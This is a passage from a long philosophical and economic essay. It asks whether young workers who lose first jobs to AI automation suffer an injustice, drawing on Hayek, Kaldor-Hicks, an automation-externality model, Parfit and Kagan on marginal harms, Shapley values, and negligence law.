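Hayek wrote that there is a genuine problem of justice in the deliberate design of political institutions, and that he had "no basic quarrel" with Rawls, though he regretted that Rawls used the term "social justice". He was quoting an early passage where Rawls says a distribution may be accepted as just if the institutions behind it satisfy the right constraints. Both men thought rules could be unjust, but they differed over whether to judge rules by the distribution they tend to produce. Rawls's later theory does, since it permits only inequalities that work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Hayek thought justice entitles a person only to coercive government rules that apply equally to everyone and are equally likely to improve anybody's chances.

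### What a government would have to know

Hayek's defenders can grant that people choose the rules and still object to correcting the results. Suppose a government wants to compensate young people who lost opportunities because of AI. It has to separate them from those who lost out because of high interest rates, and economists have not managed to do that even for whole occupations. It also has to decide who deserves help. One student may have enrolled in a bookkeeping course in 2024 despite the warnings, while another read them and switched to nursing. Hayek argued that if an authority decides which mistakes are excusable, people lose much of their reason to look ahead.

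Hayek also worried that politicians tend to protect well-organised losers at everyone else's expense, because the losses from economic change fall on a few people who know they have lost, while the gains are spread thinly among many who hardly notice. His remedy was to deliberately disregard concentrated losses and keep to rules that improve most people's prospects over time. Econlib's *Social Justice as a Tribal Remainder*, a sympathetic account of his position, quotes his standard that good rules should increase the opportunities of "any unknown person picked at random".

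The history of US Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, supports him on the dangers of discretion. According to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), officials approved 81% of applications in 1980 but fewer than 15% in 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration took a stricter approach. The economist Benjamin Hyman found that some investigators were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry, so two workers with the same loss could get different decisions depending on who handled their case.

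But this is evidence against sorting the deserving from the undeserving, which is only one way to respond. Equitable Growth recommends helping displaced workers generally, with few questions about why they lost their jobs. That is close to the uniform minimum that Hayek accepted, and it does not require knowledge that nobody has. His objection is therefore strong against compensating people specifically for losses caused by AI, but much weaker against changing a general rule.

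The standard of the random person can also hide harm to one cohort. A change that improves people's prospects in general may still harm those who look for their first job while employers are adjusting to it, and they cannot start their careers again in a better year. A person picked at random from everyone who will ever live under the new rules may have excellent prospects, even though someone picked from those who finished their studies in 2025 may not.

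### When the gains exceed the losses

Economists often defend trade and new technology by arguing that the winners gain more than the losers lose. They usually make this precise with the Kaldor-Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off.

Suppose that the accountant's new software lets her cut her fees by $40 a year for each of 1,000 customers, but one school-leaver loses a traineeship worth $18,000 a year to her. Together, the customers gain $40,000 a year. They could pay the school-leaver the full $18,000 and still be $22,000 ahead, so the change passes the test. It passes even if they pay her nothing. It would also pass if the customers were wealthy and she was destitute, because the test compares sums of money, not how much a dollar matters to the person who gains or loses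 it.

Economists still use the idea. *Aggregate Welfare with Discrete Choice Across Places and Jobs* (Baqaee and Burstein, 2026) measures a country's welfare by the resources that would be left over after winners had compensated losers. This is a sensible way to find out whether the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, and Kaldor claimed no more for it. His example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which made bread cheaper and landlords poorer. He regarded whether to compensate the landlords as a political question, not an economic one.

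Jaravel and Sager (2019), in *What Are the Price Effects of Trade?*, estimated that US trade with China brought American consumers $411,464 in benefits for each job it displaced. Americans spent an average of about $390 million a year on the products of an industry with 1,000 jobs. When the Chinese share of the market rose by one percentage point, consumer prices fell by 1.91%, which saved buyers about $7.4 million, and employment fell by about 1.8%, or 18 jobs. Buyers therefore saved roughly $410,000 for each job lost, in industries where average pay was about $33,000 a year.

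Other versions of the calculation put the benefit at about $288,000 to $478,000 per job lost. Standard models of trade predict price effects only a tenth as large, which would reduce the benefit to about $40,000 per job, not much more than a year's pay. The economists based their larger estimate on detailed price records, and the result held up under many checks. Their calculation compared industries with one another, and some displaced workers found jobs in other industries, so the benefit per job lost in the whole economy could be higher still.

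However, the figure of $411,464 per displaced job leaves out some losers whom the Kaldor-Hicks test must count. Jaravel and Sager found that prices fell mainly because American producers accepted smaller profit margins in response to Chinese competition. Each dollar that shoppers save this way is a dollar that the owners of American firms lose. Domestic goods accounted for between 44% and 85% of the fall in prices. If all of that came out of profits, the net gain was between about $60,000 and $230,000 per displaced job. Trade with China probably still passes the test, but by a much smaller margin than if the full $411,464 were a net gain.

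The economists concluded that it "may be possible to compensate" the workers who lost, but for the most part nobody did. Equitable Growth cites an estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million jobs. Trade Adjustment Assistance covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, fewer than 50,000 a year entered training, and Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. In *Structural unemployment and structural injustice*, Wong (2025) objects to arguments based on the total gain from trade because the people who lose their jobs to trade are unlikely to be the ones who gain most from it.

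The fact that the winners could compensate the losers does not settle whether they owe compensation. A thief who invests stolen money well could repay his victim and keep a profit, but that does not excuse him from repaying. Nobody stole anything from the young workers, so whether they are owed a payment has to be settled on other grounds. If they are, a large surplus makes it harder to justify not paying, since the winners could easily afford it. Sometimes the losers have also been promised help. President Kennedy won support for lower tariffs in the early 1960s by arguing that workers injured by foreign competition should not have to bear the full brunt of it. Even Hayek recognised claims against people who have voluntarily taken on an obligation.

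Hayek had a better reason than the Kaldor-Hicks test for leaving losers uncompensated. He argued that someone who loses from one change has already gained from thousands of others and will gain from more, so nearly everyone comes out ahead in the long run without compensation. This is persuasive when losses are small or brief, but less so when one loss is very large. By 2007, trade with China was saving the average American household about $1,500 a year. A worker who lost a $33,000 job would need 22 years of those savings to make up for one year without pay.

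A comparable calculation for AI would need an agreed estimate of how many jobs AI has eliminated, and economists do not have one. Even a very favourable result would show only that the gains were large enough to share.

### Are the young workers victims of an injustice?

This dispute raises four considerations for deciding whether a loss is an injustice. Severity matters because nobody can protect everyone from every disappointment. Someone must also have been able to prevent or ease the loss without an unreasonable burden, or there is no conduct to criticise. Who set the rules also matters, as does whether the losers had any say in them. Finally, people who share in the gains from a change have less reason to complain about what they lost.

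Some of the young workers lose much more than others. Many probably have a job, though a worse one than they trained for. Others have no work, and long spells of unemployment are known to damage earnings and health for years afterwards.

No government could have preserved every junior post without blocking useful changes. If high interest rates caused most of the loss, protecting young people from it would have meant higher inflation for everybody. But such a loss is much easier to soften than to prevent, for example with more training places or better support for people seeking a first job.

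As for the rules, a person who was 22 in June 2026 was too young to vote in 2020. Equitable Growth urges policymakers to reduce incentives, in the tax code and elsewhere, for employers to replace workers with machines. Where a tax system favours software over wages, legislation causes part of the fall in hiring, and Hayek's claim that nobody designed the outcome is to that extent untrue. Laws that protect existing staff can also reduce the hiring of newcomers. Hayek was especially hostile to such protection, arguing that people who demand to keep an accustomed position are denying others the same chances that got them there. This argument counts against many displaced workers, but it favours the young because they have no accustomed position to defend.

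It is too early to say how much today's 22-year-olds will share in the gains from AI. They can use AI tools as cheaply as anyone else, and higher productivity may raise their pay over the forty years they have left to work. At present, though, the clearest gains go to people who own technology shares, and few people that age own many of them.

On this evidence, most of the fall in hiring up to 2026 looks like a misfortune. It is probably partly unjust wherever tax or employment law made employers less willing to hire beginners. The case for calling it an injustice will grow stronger with each year that governments know about the loss, could ease it through general measures and do nothing. Others would already call it an injustice. Wong treats large-scale involuntary unemployment of this kind as a structural injustice in Young's sense.

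Hayekians and egalitarians could both support removing a tax bias against hiring and providing a minimum income for anyone without work. They disagree about the graduate who trained as a bookkeeper and now works in a care home. A Hayekian would say she has no further claim, because she is above the minimum and the same rules apply to her as to everyone else. An egalitarian who follows Rawls would ask whether other feasible rules would leave the least advantaged better off. That may not help her much, because a graduate with a job is seldom among the least advantaged, and the care home's cleaner would take priority. But Rawls also required fair equality of opportunity, meaning that people of similar ability should have similar prospects whatever family they come from. If the few remaining traineeships went mainly to applicants whose parents knew the employer, she would have a complaint that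 a Hayekian would not recognise.

Evidence could narrow this disagreement. A Hayekian who objects mainly to official discretion should be willing to consider a training grant that everyone receives on the same terms. An egalitarian should take seriously the evidence that some programmes failed to reach most of the people they were meant for. They would still disagree about whether people who must live under economic rules are entitled to a share of what those rules produce, or only to equal treatment under them.

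## Working out what each contributor adds

In the invented town, each of the ten employers closed one traineeship, so each added one to the total. A firm's contribution is harder to work out when its decision also affects people it never employed. A clerk who loses her job stops buying things, and the businesses she bought from earn less, whatever they decided about AI themselves. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) works out how much of such a loss one firm causes and how little of it that firm bears. The rest is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who made the decision. The paper's model can also be used to test two common excuses: that one firm's share makes no difference, and that a rival would have done the same thing anyway.

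### Ten firms that share their customers

Suppose ten competing firms each have 1,000 positions, and each position pays one wage a year. An AI system can do the work of any position for 0.30 of a wage, so a firm saves s = 0.70 of a wage for each position it automates. The firm also has to pay to fit the system into its business, and this cost rises as it moves from easy tasks to awkward ones. If the firm has already automated a share α of its positions, converting the next one costs k × α wages. With k = 1, the first position costs almost nothing to convert, and the one at the halfway mark costs half a wage.

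A displaced worker finds other income worth 0.30 of her old wage, so she loses 0.70. She used to spend half her income on what these ten firms sell, so together they lose ℓ = 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 of a wage in sales. Since the ten firms share the market equally, the firm that displaced her loses only a tenth of that, ℓ/N = 0.035, and its nine rivals lose the other 0.315.

A firm keeps automating as long as the next position adds to its profit. Automating that position saves 0.70 but costs α to convert and 0.035 in lost sales, so the firm stops when α reaches 0.70 − 0.035 = 0.665, or in general (s − ℓ/N)/k. A single owner of all ten firms would count the whole 0.35 in lost sales and stop at 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35, or (s − ℓ)/k. The competing firms therefore automate 66.5% of their positions, although their combined profit would be highest at 35%.

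| Per firm, in yearly wages | No automation | 35% automated | 66.5% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by using AI | 0 | 245 | 466 |
| Cost of converting positions | 0 | 61 | 221 |
| Lost sales | 0 | 123 | 233 |
| Change in profit | 0 | +61 | +12 |
| Income of the original 1,000 workers | 1,000 | 755 | 535 |

At 66.5%, each firm earns about 50 wages less than it would if all ten had stopped at 35%, and its original workers have about 220 wages less. A firm that knows all these figures in advance still maximizes its profit by choosing 66.5%, because its rivals' automation lowers its profit without changing what it gains from converting one more position. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy because it is best whatever the others do. Each firm automates more as competition increases. A monopolist would stop at 35%, two firms would each go to 52.5%, and firms in a very crowded market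 would approach 70%.

### What one firm could do alone

Suppose one firm holds to 35% while the other nine go to 66.5%. It keeps 315 people it would otherwise have replaced. It gives up 220.5 wages of savings but avoids about 160 in conversion costs and keeps 11 in sales, so its profit falls by about 50 wages, or 0.05 of a wage per position. Its workers keep 220.5 wages of income, about 0.22 per position. The savings and the workers' income match only because AI costs 0.30 of a wage, the same amount a displaced worker recovers. The nine rivals together gain about 99 wages in sales without doing anything.

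Each wage of profit that the firm gives up therefore preserves more than four wages of its workers' income. Holding back only a little costs even less per wage preserved, because at 66.5% converting the last positions saves barely more than it costs. A firm that spares ten of them loses only a twentieth of one wage, while the ten workers keep seven wages between them. A manager in this market would be wrong to say that the firm could not afford any restraint, though the manager of a firm with thin margins might truthfully say that it could not afford to go down to 35%.

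### How far to trust the figures

The numbers for AI's cost, workers' spending and replaced income come from an illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, who have not measured them in any industry. Using ten firms and k = 1 keeps the arithmetic easy, but the result depends heavily on k. If k were 0.35 or less, a single owner would automate everything, just as the competing firms would. The gap between the two rates would then vanish, but workers would be left with only 30% of their former income. The 35% benchmark counts only profit, so an outcome can be efficient by that measure even when workers have lost most of their income.

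The assumption that is hardest to match to a real industry is that workers spend half their income on what their own sector sells. Few bookkeepers spend that much on bookkeeping. If they spent 1%, the firms would automate 69.9% of positions when 69.3% would be best for them jointly, which is too small a gap to be much of a trap. A share of one half makes sense only if the "sector" is something like the whole mass market, which contains far more than ten firms. Whatever the share, a person whose job the firm keeps is still better off by 0.70 of a wage. The claim that firms are ruining their own customers is therefore much less secure than the claim that one firm's restraint preserves income for its own staff.

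The model also assumes a fixed share of income that displaced people recover. The bookkeeping graduate who now works in a care home may earn, say, four fifths of what she would have earned as a bookkeeper. If displaced people recover 80% of their income instead of 30%, the firms automate 69% of positions when 60% would be best for them, so the gap shrinks from 31.5 percentage points to nine. The gap would close if everyone found work at equal pay. If displaced people moved into better-paid work, competing firms would automate too little, because each would get only a tenth of the extra business it created. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas regard this as unlikely for now, because workers who lost jobs in the past usually suffered large, lasting earnings losses.

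If owners spend 30% of their profits on the sector's goods, rather than none as in the basic version, firms' automation rate falls only from 66.5% to about 65.2%. Falling wages also narrow the gap by making automation less attractive, but they would close it only if they fell to the cost of the AI. Giving workers a share of profits helps somewhat, while more capable AI widens the gap. When a machine produces more than the person it replaces, each firm also automates to take customers from its rivals, but none gains any because they all do it.

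A more basic problem is that the calculations leave out the effect on buyers. Every firm in the basic model produces as much after automating as before, so when spending falls, prices fall too. Customers whose incomes have not changed get more for their money, so part of the firms' lost revenue is a gain to those customers. Ignoring this gain leads to odd results. With the figures above, a planner who valued a dollar of workers' income at just half a dollar of profit would forbid all automation. When discussing more productive AI, the two economists acknowledge that their measure understates what people gain from lower prices.

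They also defend the assumption that other spending does not make up for the lost spending. Workers' lost income goes largely to owners, who save more of it and spend the rest on things that mass-market firms do not make. Normally, the extra saving would push interest rates down until someone borrowed and spent the money. They argue that this fails when rates are already near zero or when workers' losses are permanent, since people will not borrow against wages that will not return.

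Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, start from the same externality but give the central bank a larger role. If the bank does nothing, automation can cause a slump. If it sets interest rates to maintain full employment, the same automation causes a boom, and after some time workers consume more than before, because total output has grown by more than their share of it has shrunk. The bank may struggle to do this, because it has to tolerate higher inflation early on and may later be unable to cut rates any further. If Fornaro and Wolf are right, a firm cannot work out from its own payroll how much spending it has destroyed, because the answer depends partly on what the central bank does next.

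Zorzi (2023), in work with Martin Beraja, argues that firms automate too much even without any lost sales. Displaced workers take time to find new work, and many cannot borrow to support themselves in the meantime. When firms decide how fast to automate, they don't consider that these workers need income most at the beginning. On this account, even a monopolist would automate too quickly, and a government that cared only about efficiency would still have a reason to slow automation.

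Scott Santens, who campaigns for a universal basic income, accepts that the trap exists but denies that automation is the harm. Writing in Forward Future, he argues that laid-off workers stop spending only because societies made a rule that ties income to having a job. He also complains that the model treats a basic income as a fixed sum that cannot affect a firm's decision, when in practice a secure income might help people retrain or hold out for better work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that their finding covers only the version of basic income they modelled. Santens's point about the rule adds the legislature to the list of contributors, because ℓ would be zero if it had arranged for displaced workers to recover all their income. The firms remain on the list, since under current rules people do lose income when a firm replaces them.

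Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present all this as a weakness in how markets work, and do not claim that it has already caused a crisis. Falling profits during mass layoffs would be the sign, but they write that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to produce it.

### "My share makes no difference"

Now suppose that the market has 10,000 firms instead of ten, and that a wage is $40,000. One firm replaces 315 more people than would be best for the firms jointly. The others lose sales, but each loses only about $441 a year, too little for a business with 1,000 positions to notice. If all 10,000 firms do the same, these small losses add up to about $4.4 million a year for each firm.

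Derek Parfit described a case with this structure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the victim ends up in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought it obvious that these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly. He concluded that an act can be wrong because of effects too small to perceive, or because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

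Shelly Kagan tried to reach a similar result without appealing to sets of acts. "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011) describes a butcher who orders chickens in batches of 25. Only one purchase in 25 triggers a new order, so a customer who doesn't know where she stands in the sequence has a one-in-25 chance of causing the deaths of 25 chickens. Her expected effect is one chicken, the same as if the butcher had ordered each bird separately. Kagan thought the same reasoning covers Parfit's torturers. If someone asked a victim after every turn how he felt, his answer would have to change at some point, so some turn must make a difference, and any torturer might be the one who makes it.

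Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains contain waste and spare stock that absorb small changes, so a buyer's chance of triggering anything may be far lower than an estimate based on averages. For example, a bookkeeping firm might review its staffing once a year and close one junior post if at least 25 clients have switched to software. If about ten usually switch, a client who does so is very unlikely to cause a job loss, but the clients as a group are unlikely to cause one either. The objection matters in a year when everyone can see that about 45 will switch. The post is then almost certain to go, and each of the 45 can truthfully say that it would have gone even if she had not switched. By Kagan's calculation, her expected effect is close to zero, although the 45 together caused the whole loss.

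Julia Nefsky challenges Kagan's claim that there must be a trigger. Words like "severe" have no sharp boundary. One more grain of sand never turns a non-heap into a heap, yet enough grains make one, and pain may build up in the same way. On her view, a victim who gives a new answer after turn 612 may have changed only how he describes a pain that is no worse than it was at turn 611. If so, there may be no single turn with a large effect that each torturer risks making.

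Neither objection applies to the firms in the model. The effects there are proportional, with no spare stock to absorb the loss. Each position that a firm automates, from the first to the last, reduces a worker's income by 0.70 of a wage and the sector's sales by 0.35 of a wage. When one firm of ten holds to 35%, it preserves exactly a tenth of the workers' income that all ten would preserve by doing the same. The quantity isn't vague either, because $441 is a definite sum. A follower of Nefsky could still ask whether losing $441 makes a large business worse off in any way that matters, but the 315 people who lost their jobs are clearly worse off in a way that matters.

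This assumes that effects are proportional, but employment comes in whole jobs. A shop whose sales fall by 1% may keep all its staff or close. The direct effect of an employer's own decision is still easy to see, since a firm that recruits eight graduates instead of ten has removed two openings. The no-difference excuse is therefore weakest for employers. It is stronger for their customers and shareholders, whose individual effects on staffing usually can't be traced. Christopher Kutz bases accountability on taking part in a joint project, not on making a difference. A critic of those customers could use his account, but would first have to show that they had such a project.

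### "A rival would do it anyway"

The second excuse is often stated more strongly, as the claim that competition leaves a firm no choice. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, reads the model as Marx's theory of coercive competition restated in modern economic terms. Marx held that competition compels each business to do what it must to survive, even though the results undermine them all. The comparison fits the model's outcome, but it fits the compulsion less well. In the model, a firm would choose 66.5% automation even if its rivals automated nothing, so its own savings motivate it, not pressure from them. Firms do face that pressure when AI also raises output, because a firm that holds back then loses customers to firms that don't.

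Rivals cancel the benefit of one firm's restraint only if they automate more when it automates less. The fact that they are also automating doesn't show that they would. In the basic model, each of the nine rivals automates 66.5% whatever the tenth firm does, so the 315 people the tenth firm keeps are a net gain in employment.

The claim can become true if restraint makes the firm lose business. The firm that held to 35% employs 650 people instead of 335. Suppose its higher costs drive a tenth of its orders to its rivals. It then has work for 585 people, and the rivals, using their own mix of people and machines, need another 33 or 34 to fill the orders they gain. That makes about 618 jobs, compared with 335 if the firm had automated like everyone else, so restraint still preserves about 283 jobs, down from 315. The share of the benefit that is cancelled equals the share of orders lost. Replacement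 therefore cancels the whole benefit only if the firm loses all its business, for instance because it goes bankrupt and its rivals take over its customers.

Restraint could also fail to help if workers were scarce. If every graduate already had a suitable job, a firm that recruited two more would have to take them from other employers. This does not apply while young people cannot find a first job, but it would become relevant if hiring recovered.

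The excuse that someone else would have done the work is much stronger when one particular piece of work is going to be automated and several suppliers could do it. Suppose a bank has decided to replace 40 clerks and asks a software company to build the system. If the company declines and an equally good competitor starts the next morning, the clerks still lose their jobs. But if the competitor needs six months longer, the refusal gives each clerk another six months' wages, or 20 years' wages in total. Anyone who relies on this excuse needs to say who the replacement would have been and how soon they could have started.

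Even when an excuse of this kind is true, it shows only that refusing would not have helped the clerks. The company's work still counts as a cause of their replacement on Dennis Thompson's test. Philosophers disagree about how much weight someone deciding whether to refuse should give to the fact that refusing would not help. Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job researching them. If he turns it down, it will go to a keener researcher. Someone who counts only consequences would tell George to accept. Williams thought this left out George's special relation to his own actions, as opposed to what someone else does because he refused.

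A group of firms that restrained themselves together would achieve more, but their agreement would be hard to enforce. Five of the ten firms, acting for their joint profit, would choose 52.5%. If all ten agreed on 35%, any one of them could gain about 50 wages a year by quietly going back to 66.5%, which would cost each of the others about 11 wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on automation because they conclude that voluntary agreements will not last and that the firms need an outside authority.

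### Dividing a loss that has several causes

When effects are proportional, the total is easy to divide. Each of the ten firms at 66.5% has cost its original workers 465.5 wages, and the ten amounts add up to the total. This method fails when contributions interact, as they do in many real cases.

Suppose three firms offer all the traineeships in a district. Firm A has six, B has four and C has two. The local college runs a course that needs at least seven trainees to stay open, and six other students also attend it. All three firms close their traineeships. The twelve trainees lose their places, the course closes, and the six other students lose theirs, so the total loss is 18 places.

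The obvious way to measure a firm's contribution is to ask what would have happened if it alone had kept its traineeships. If A had done so, there would have been six trainees, one too few to keep the course open, so A's decision made a difference of six places. By the same test, B's made a difference of four and C's a difference of two. These add up to 12, so the loss of the six college seats is attributed to no firm, although the seats would have survived if all the firms had kept their trainees.

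The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way round this problem in 1953. If the firms close their traineeships one after another, each closure adds some number of places to the loss. Shapley's method averages the number each firm adds over every possible order of closing.

| Order of closing | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 4 | 2 |
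| B, C, A | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 10 | 5 | 3 |

In four of the six orders, A's closure takes the college below seven trainees, so A's average includes four of the six seats. B's and C's closures each do so in one order, so B and C get one seat each. The shares of 10, 5 and 3 add up to 18.

Shapley proved that no other method meets four conditions together. The shares must add up to the total. Contributors who always add the same amount must get the same share, and one who never adds anything must get none. When two losses are combined, each contributor's share must be the sum of its shares of the separate losses. These conditions are reasonable, and under them an investigator doesn't need to find out which firm moved first.

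But someone has to decide who counts as a contributor before the calculation can begin. The six students lost their seats partly because the college insisted on a minimum of seven, a rule it could have waived. If the college is added as a fourth contributor, the same method gives it 3.5 places, B 4.5 and C 2.5, and A's share falls from 10 to 7.5, although the facts are the same. A could cut its share further by adding the council that funds the college, and every contributor has a motive to propose such additions. The choice of contributors depends on whom people think they may reasonably ask to act differently, which averaging cannot determine.

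The calculation also needs a baseline for each contributor. It currently assumes that A could have kept all six trainees. If A had lost half its orders and could have supported only three, it would be fair to attribute the other three lost places to the fall in orders, and A's share would be even smaller.

Even when the list of contributors and their baselines are agreed, a contributor's share of the cause does not determine its share of the blame. Suppose A closed its traineeships because it was close to bankruptcy, while C had plenty of work and closed its two to spite the head of the college. C has the smallest causal share of the three firms, yet it may be the only one that deserves any blame. A may be fully justified in closing its six places and still owe an explanation for the students' lost seats, if it had known for months that the college needed seven trainees and never warned anyone.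 If A did not know, whether it owes that explanation depends on whether it should have asked.

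## Testing for negligence

Firm A closed its six traineeships without asking whether the college could keep its course open. If it should have asked, it was negligent. Negligence, or failing to take the care one owes to others, is the usual ground for finding someone at fault when nobody wanted the result. We start with the law because lawyers have worked out the parts of negligence in more detail than philosophers have.

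### What a claimant has to prove

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove four things:

1. The defendant owed her a duty of care.
2. The defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
3. The breach caused her loss.
4. The loss was of a kind that the duty covered.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains, a plaintiff has to show that each element of negligence is more probable than not. That requirement alone would defeat the claims of most people who failed to get a job. For example, each applicant rejected by the firm that cut its graduate intake had only about a one-in-a-hundred chance of having been affected by the cut.

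The fourth element is easy to overlook. In the UK Supreme Court's *Khan (Respondent) v Meadows (Appellant)*, a woman asked her doctors whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and one wrongly reassured her. Her son was born with haemophilia and, by coincidence, autism. She would have ended the pregnancy had she known about the gene, so the mistake was a cause of the costs of both conditions. The doctor had to pay about £1.4 million for the haemophilia, but not the further £7.6 million or so for the autism, because the woman had consulted the doctor only about haemophilia.

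The judges in that case also recommended that courts ask first whether the law protects people against this type of loss, then which risks the defendant had a duty to guard against, and only then whether the defendant was careless. A claim over lost job openings would probably fail before the court examined how the employer made its decision.

### How much care is enough

The best-known test for breach comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) had to decide who should pay for the *Anna C*, a barge that sank with her cargo of flour in New York Harbor in January 1944. Men from a tug had cast off a line at a crowded pier, and six barges drifted away. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but the bargee, the man employed to look after her, had gone ashore the previous afternoon,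 and nobody noticed the leak.

Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability multiplied by the gravity of the injury (B < P × L).

He put no numbers into the formula, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a barge and her cargo are worth $100,000, and on a busy day an unattended barge has a one-in-1,000 chance of sinking. The expected loss is $100. If a bargee costs $10 a day, the owner should keep him on board. In a quiet harbour, where the chance is one in 50,000, the expected loss is only $2, so the bargee may go ashore.

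Hand decided that the owner should have had someone on board during daylight working hours. He left open whether the same was true at night, saying "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He also treated breach and causation separately. The tug's men would have ignored any protest from the bargee, so his absence did not cause the barges to break loose, and the owner could recover the full cost of the collision. But a man on board would have prevented the sinking, so the owner had to bear a third of that loss.

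In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) rejected a defence that an employer might raise, that it did only what every other firm in its trade was doing. In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York ran into a gale and lost a barge each. With a working radio, the masters would have heard the forecast in time to take shelter. The tugs' owner supplied no radios, and the masters' own sets were out of order. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios. Hand held the owner liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap and useful device.

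The ruling is a little narrower than that phrase suggests. Hand also found no settled custom about radios in the trade, since some tugs had them and others did not. The tugs' owner had agreed to tow the barges, so nobody doubted that it owed them a duty of care. The case shows that a firm cannot excuse a breach of its duty of care by pointing to its rivals, but it does not show that the firm has such a duty.

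### A firm that fails the test

In the automation model, holding back while its rivals automated would have cost a firm about 0.05 of a wage per position and preserved about 0.22 of a wage in income for its workers. The model treats the workers' loss as certain, so P is 1, B is 0.05 and P × L is 0.22. A firm that automates 66.5% of its positions, as its rivals do, therefore fails the test by a wide margin. It would pass only if the chance of that loss were below about 23%.

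The formula is even more demanding if we apply it to one position at a time. Automating the first position adds 0.665 of a wage to the firm's profit, but the worker loses 0.70, so the firm should not automate anything. This result depends heavily on how much displaced workers earn afterwards. If they recovered 80% of their pay instead of 30%, each would lose 0.20 of a wage, and the firm could automate 49% of its positions, compared with the 69% that would maximize its profit.

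A judge who used the formula this way would therefore have to set a permitted rate of automation for each firm, based on how soon its former staff were likely to find other work. The judge would also have to estimate what customers gained from lower prices, which the calculation leaves out. The flour on the *Anna C* was lost to everyone when the barge sank, whereas much of the money a firm stops paying in wages goes to someone else.

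### Why no court would hold the firm liable

The claim would fail at the first element, because the firm had no legal duty to protect its workers or its rivals from this kind of loss. Employment contracts and dismissal laws may entitle departing staff to notice or severance pay, but a firm can comply with these and still automate 66.5% of its positions.

Courts have long refused to compensate people for losses caused by competition. The leading English case is *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co*, which the House of Lords decided in 1891. A group of shipowners wanted to keep the Mogul company out of their trade with China. They gave rebates to customers who shipped only with them, sent extra ships to undercut Mogul's prices, and threatened to drop agents who worked for it. Mogul sued and lost because the shipowners had used no violence, fraud or other unlawful means. One appeal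 judge described their conduct as "a war of competition waged in the interest of their own trade".

Competition law would now forbid much of this in Britain. But Ross (1996), in *The Evolving Tort of Conspiracy to Restrain Trade Under Canadian Common Law*, found that Canadian courts had never rejected the ruling that victims of such a scheme cannot sue for conspiracy unless the schemers acted from malice. Mogul had not sued for negligence, so the case does not settle what a careless firm owes. But if Mogul had no claim against shipowners who set out to take its business, it would be odd to give one to people who lose out because a firm pursued its own trade without thinking of them.

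The other obstacle is the rule on pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to her property. Cuéllar (2019), in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, explained the rule for the Supreme Court of California. In October 2015, an underground gas storage facility near Los Angeles began a leak that lasted four months. About 15,000 people moved away, and local businesses lost their customers. The businesses said the gas company had been negligent. The court held that even if it had been, the company owed them no duty to prevent purely financial losses.

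The court's main reason was that it could find no sensible limit on who could recover. The businesses wanted compensation for everyone trading within five miles of the leak. Cuéllar asked why a shop 4.9 miles away should recover its lost profits when one 5.1 miles away could not. Suppliers and employees would then bring claims too. Courts in Connecticut and the District of Columbia had already turned down workers who lost wages when an explosion or a flood closed their workplaces. A graduate whom no firm hired has a weaker claim than those workers, who already had jobs.

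New Jersey is an exception. In 1985, its highest court let an airline sue for income it lost when a railway fire closed an airport terminal for twelve hours. The court required an "identifiable class" of victims, meaning that the defendant had particular reason to expect their presence, their approximate numbers and the type of loss they would suffer. The trainees whom one college sends to one firm every summer might form such a class, but all Americans aged 22 to 25 would not. Other courts have mostly declined to follow New Jersey.

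### Should moral judgement follow the law?

Many of the courts' reasons are about lawsuits and do not show that the defendant behaved well. Farnsworth (2016), who was responsible for drafting an influential restatement of this part of American law, gives two main reasons in *The Economic Loss Rule*. One is that financial losses spread so far that a brief lapse could bring ruinous liability. For example, a driver who carelessly blocks a bridge might have to pay every business on the other side. But moral criticism does not bankrupt anyone, so this is no reason to withhold it.

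His other main reason is that financial losses usually arise from deals, and people who make deals can protect themselves through contracts or insurance. A school-leaver has neither protection, because she has no contract with the firm that decides not to recruit, and unemployment insurance generally covers people who have already worked. Farnsworth himself calls it "mostly nonsense" to think that losing money is always less serious than being injured.

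The English Court of Appeal gave another reason in *SCM (United Kingdom) Ltd v W J Whittall and Son Ltd* (1970), where workmen had damaged a cable and cut off the electricity to several factories. The court, with Lord Denning presiding, said it was better to spread the economic loss among all the sufferers than to make one party bear it all. That is sensible when a hundred factories each lose an afternoon's work, but much less persuasive when young people each lose a first job, because each person's share of the loss is then heavy.

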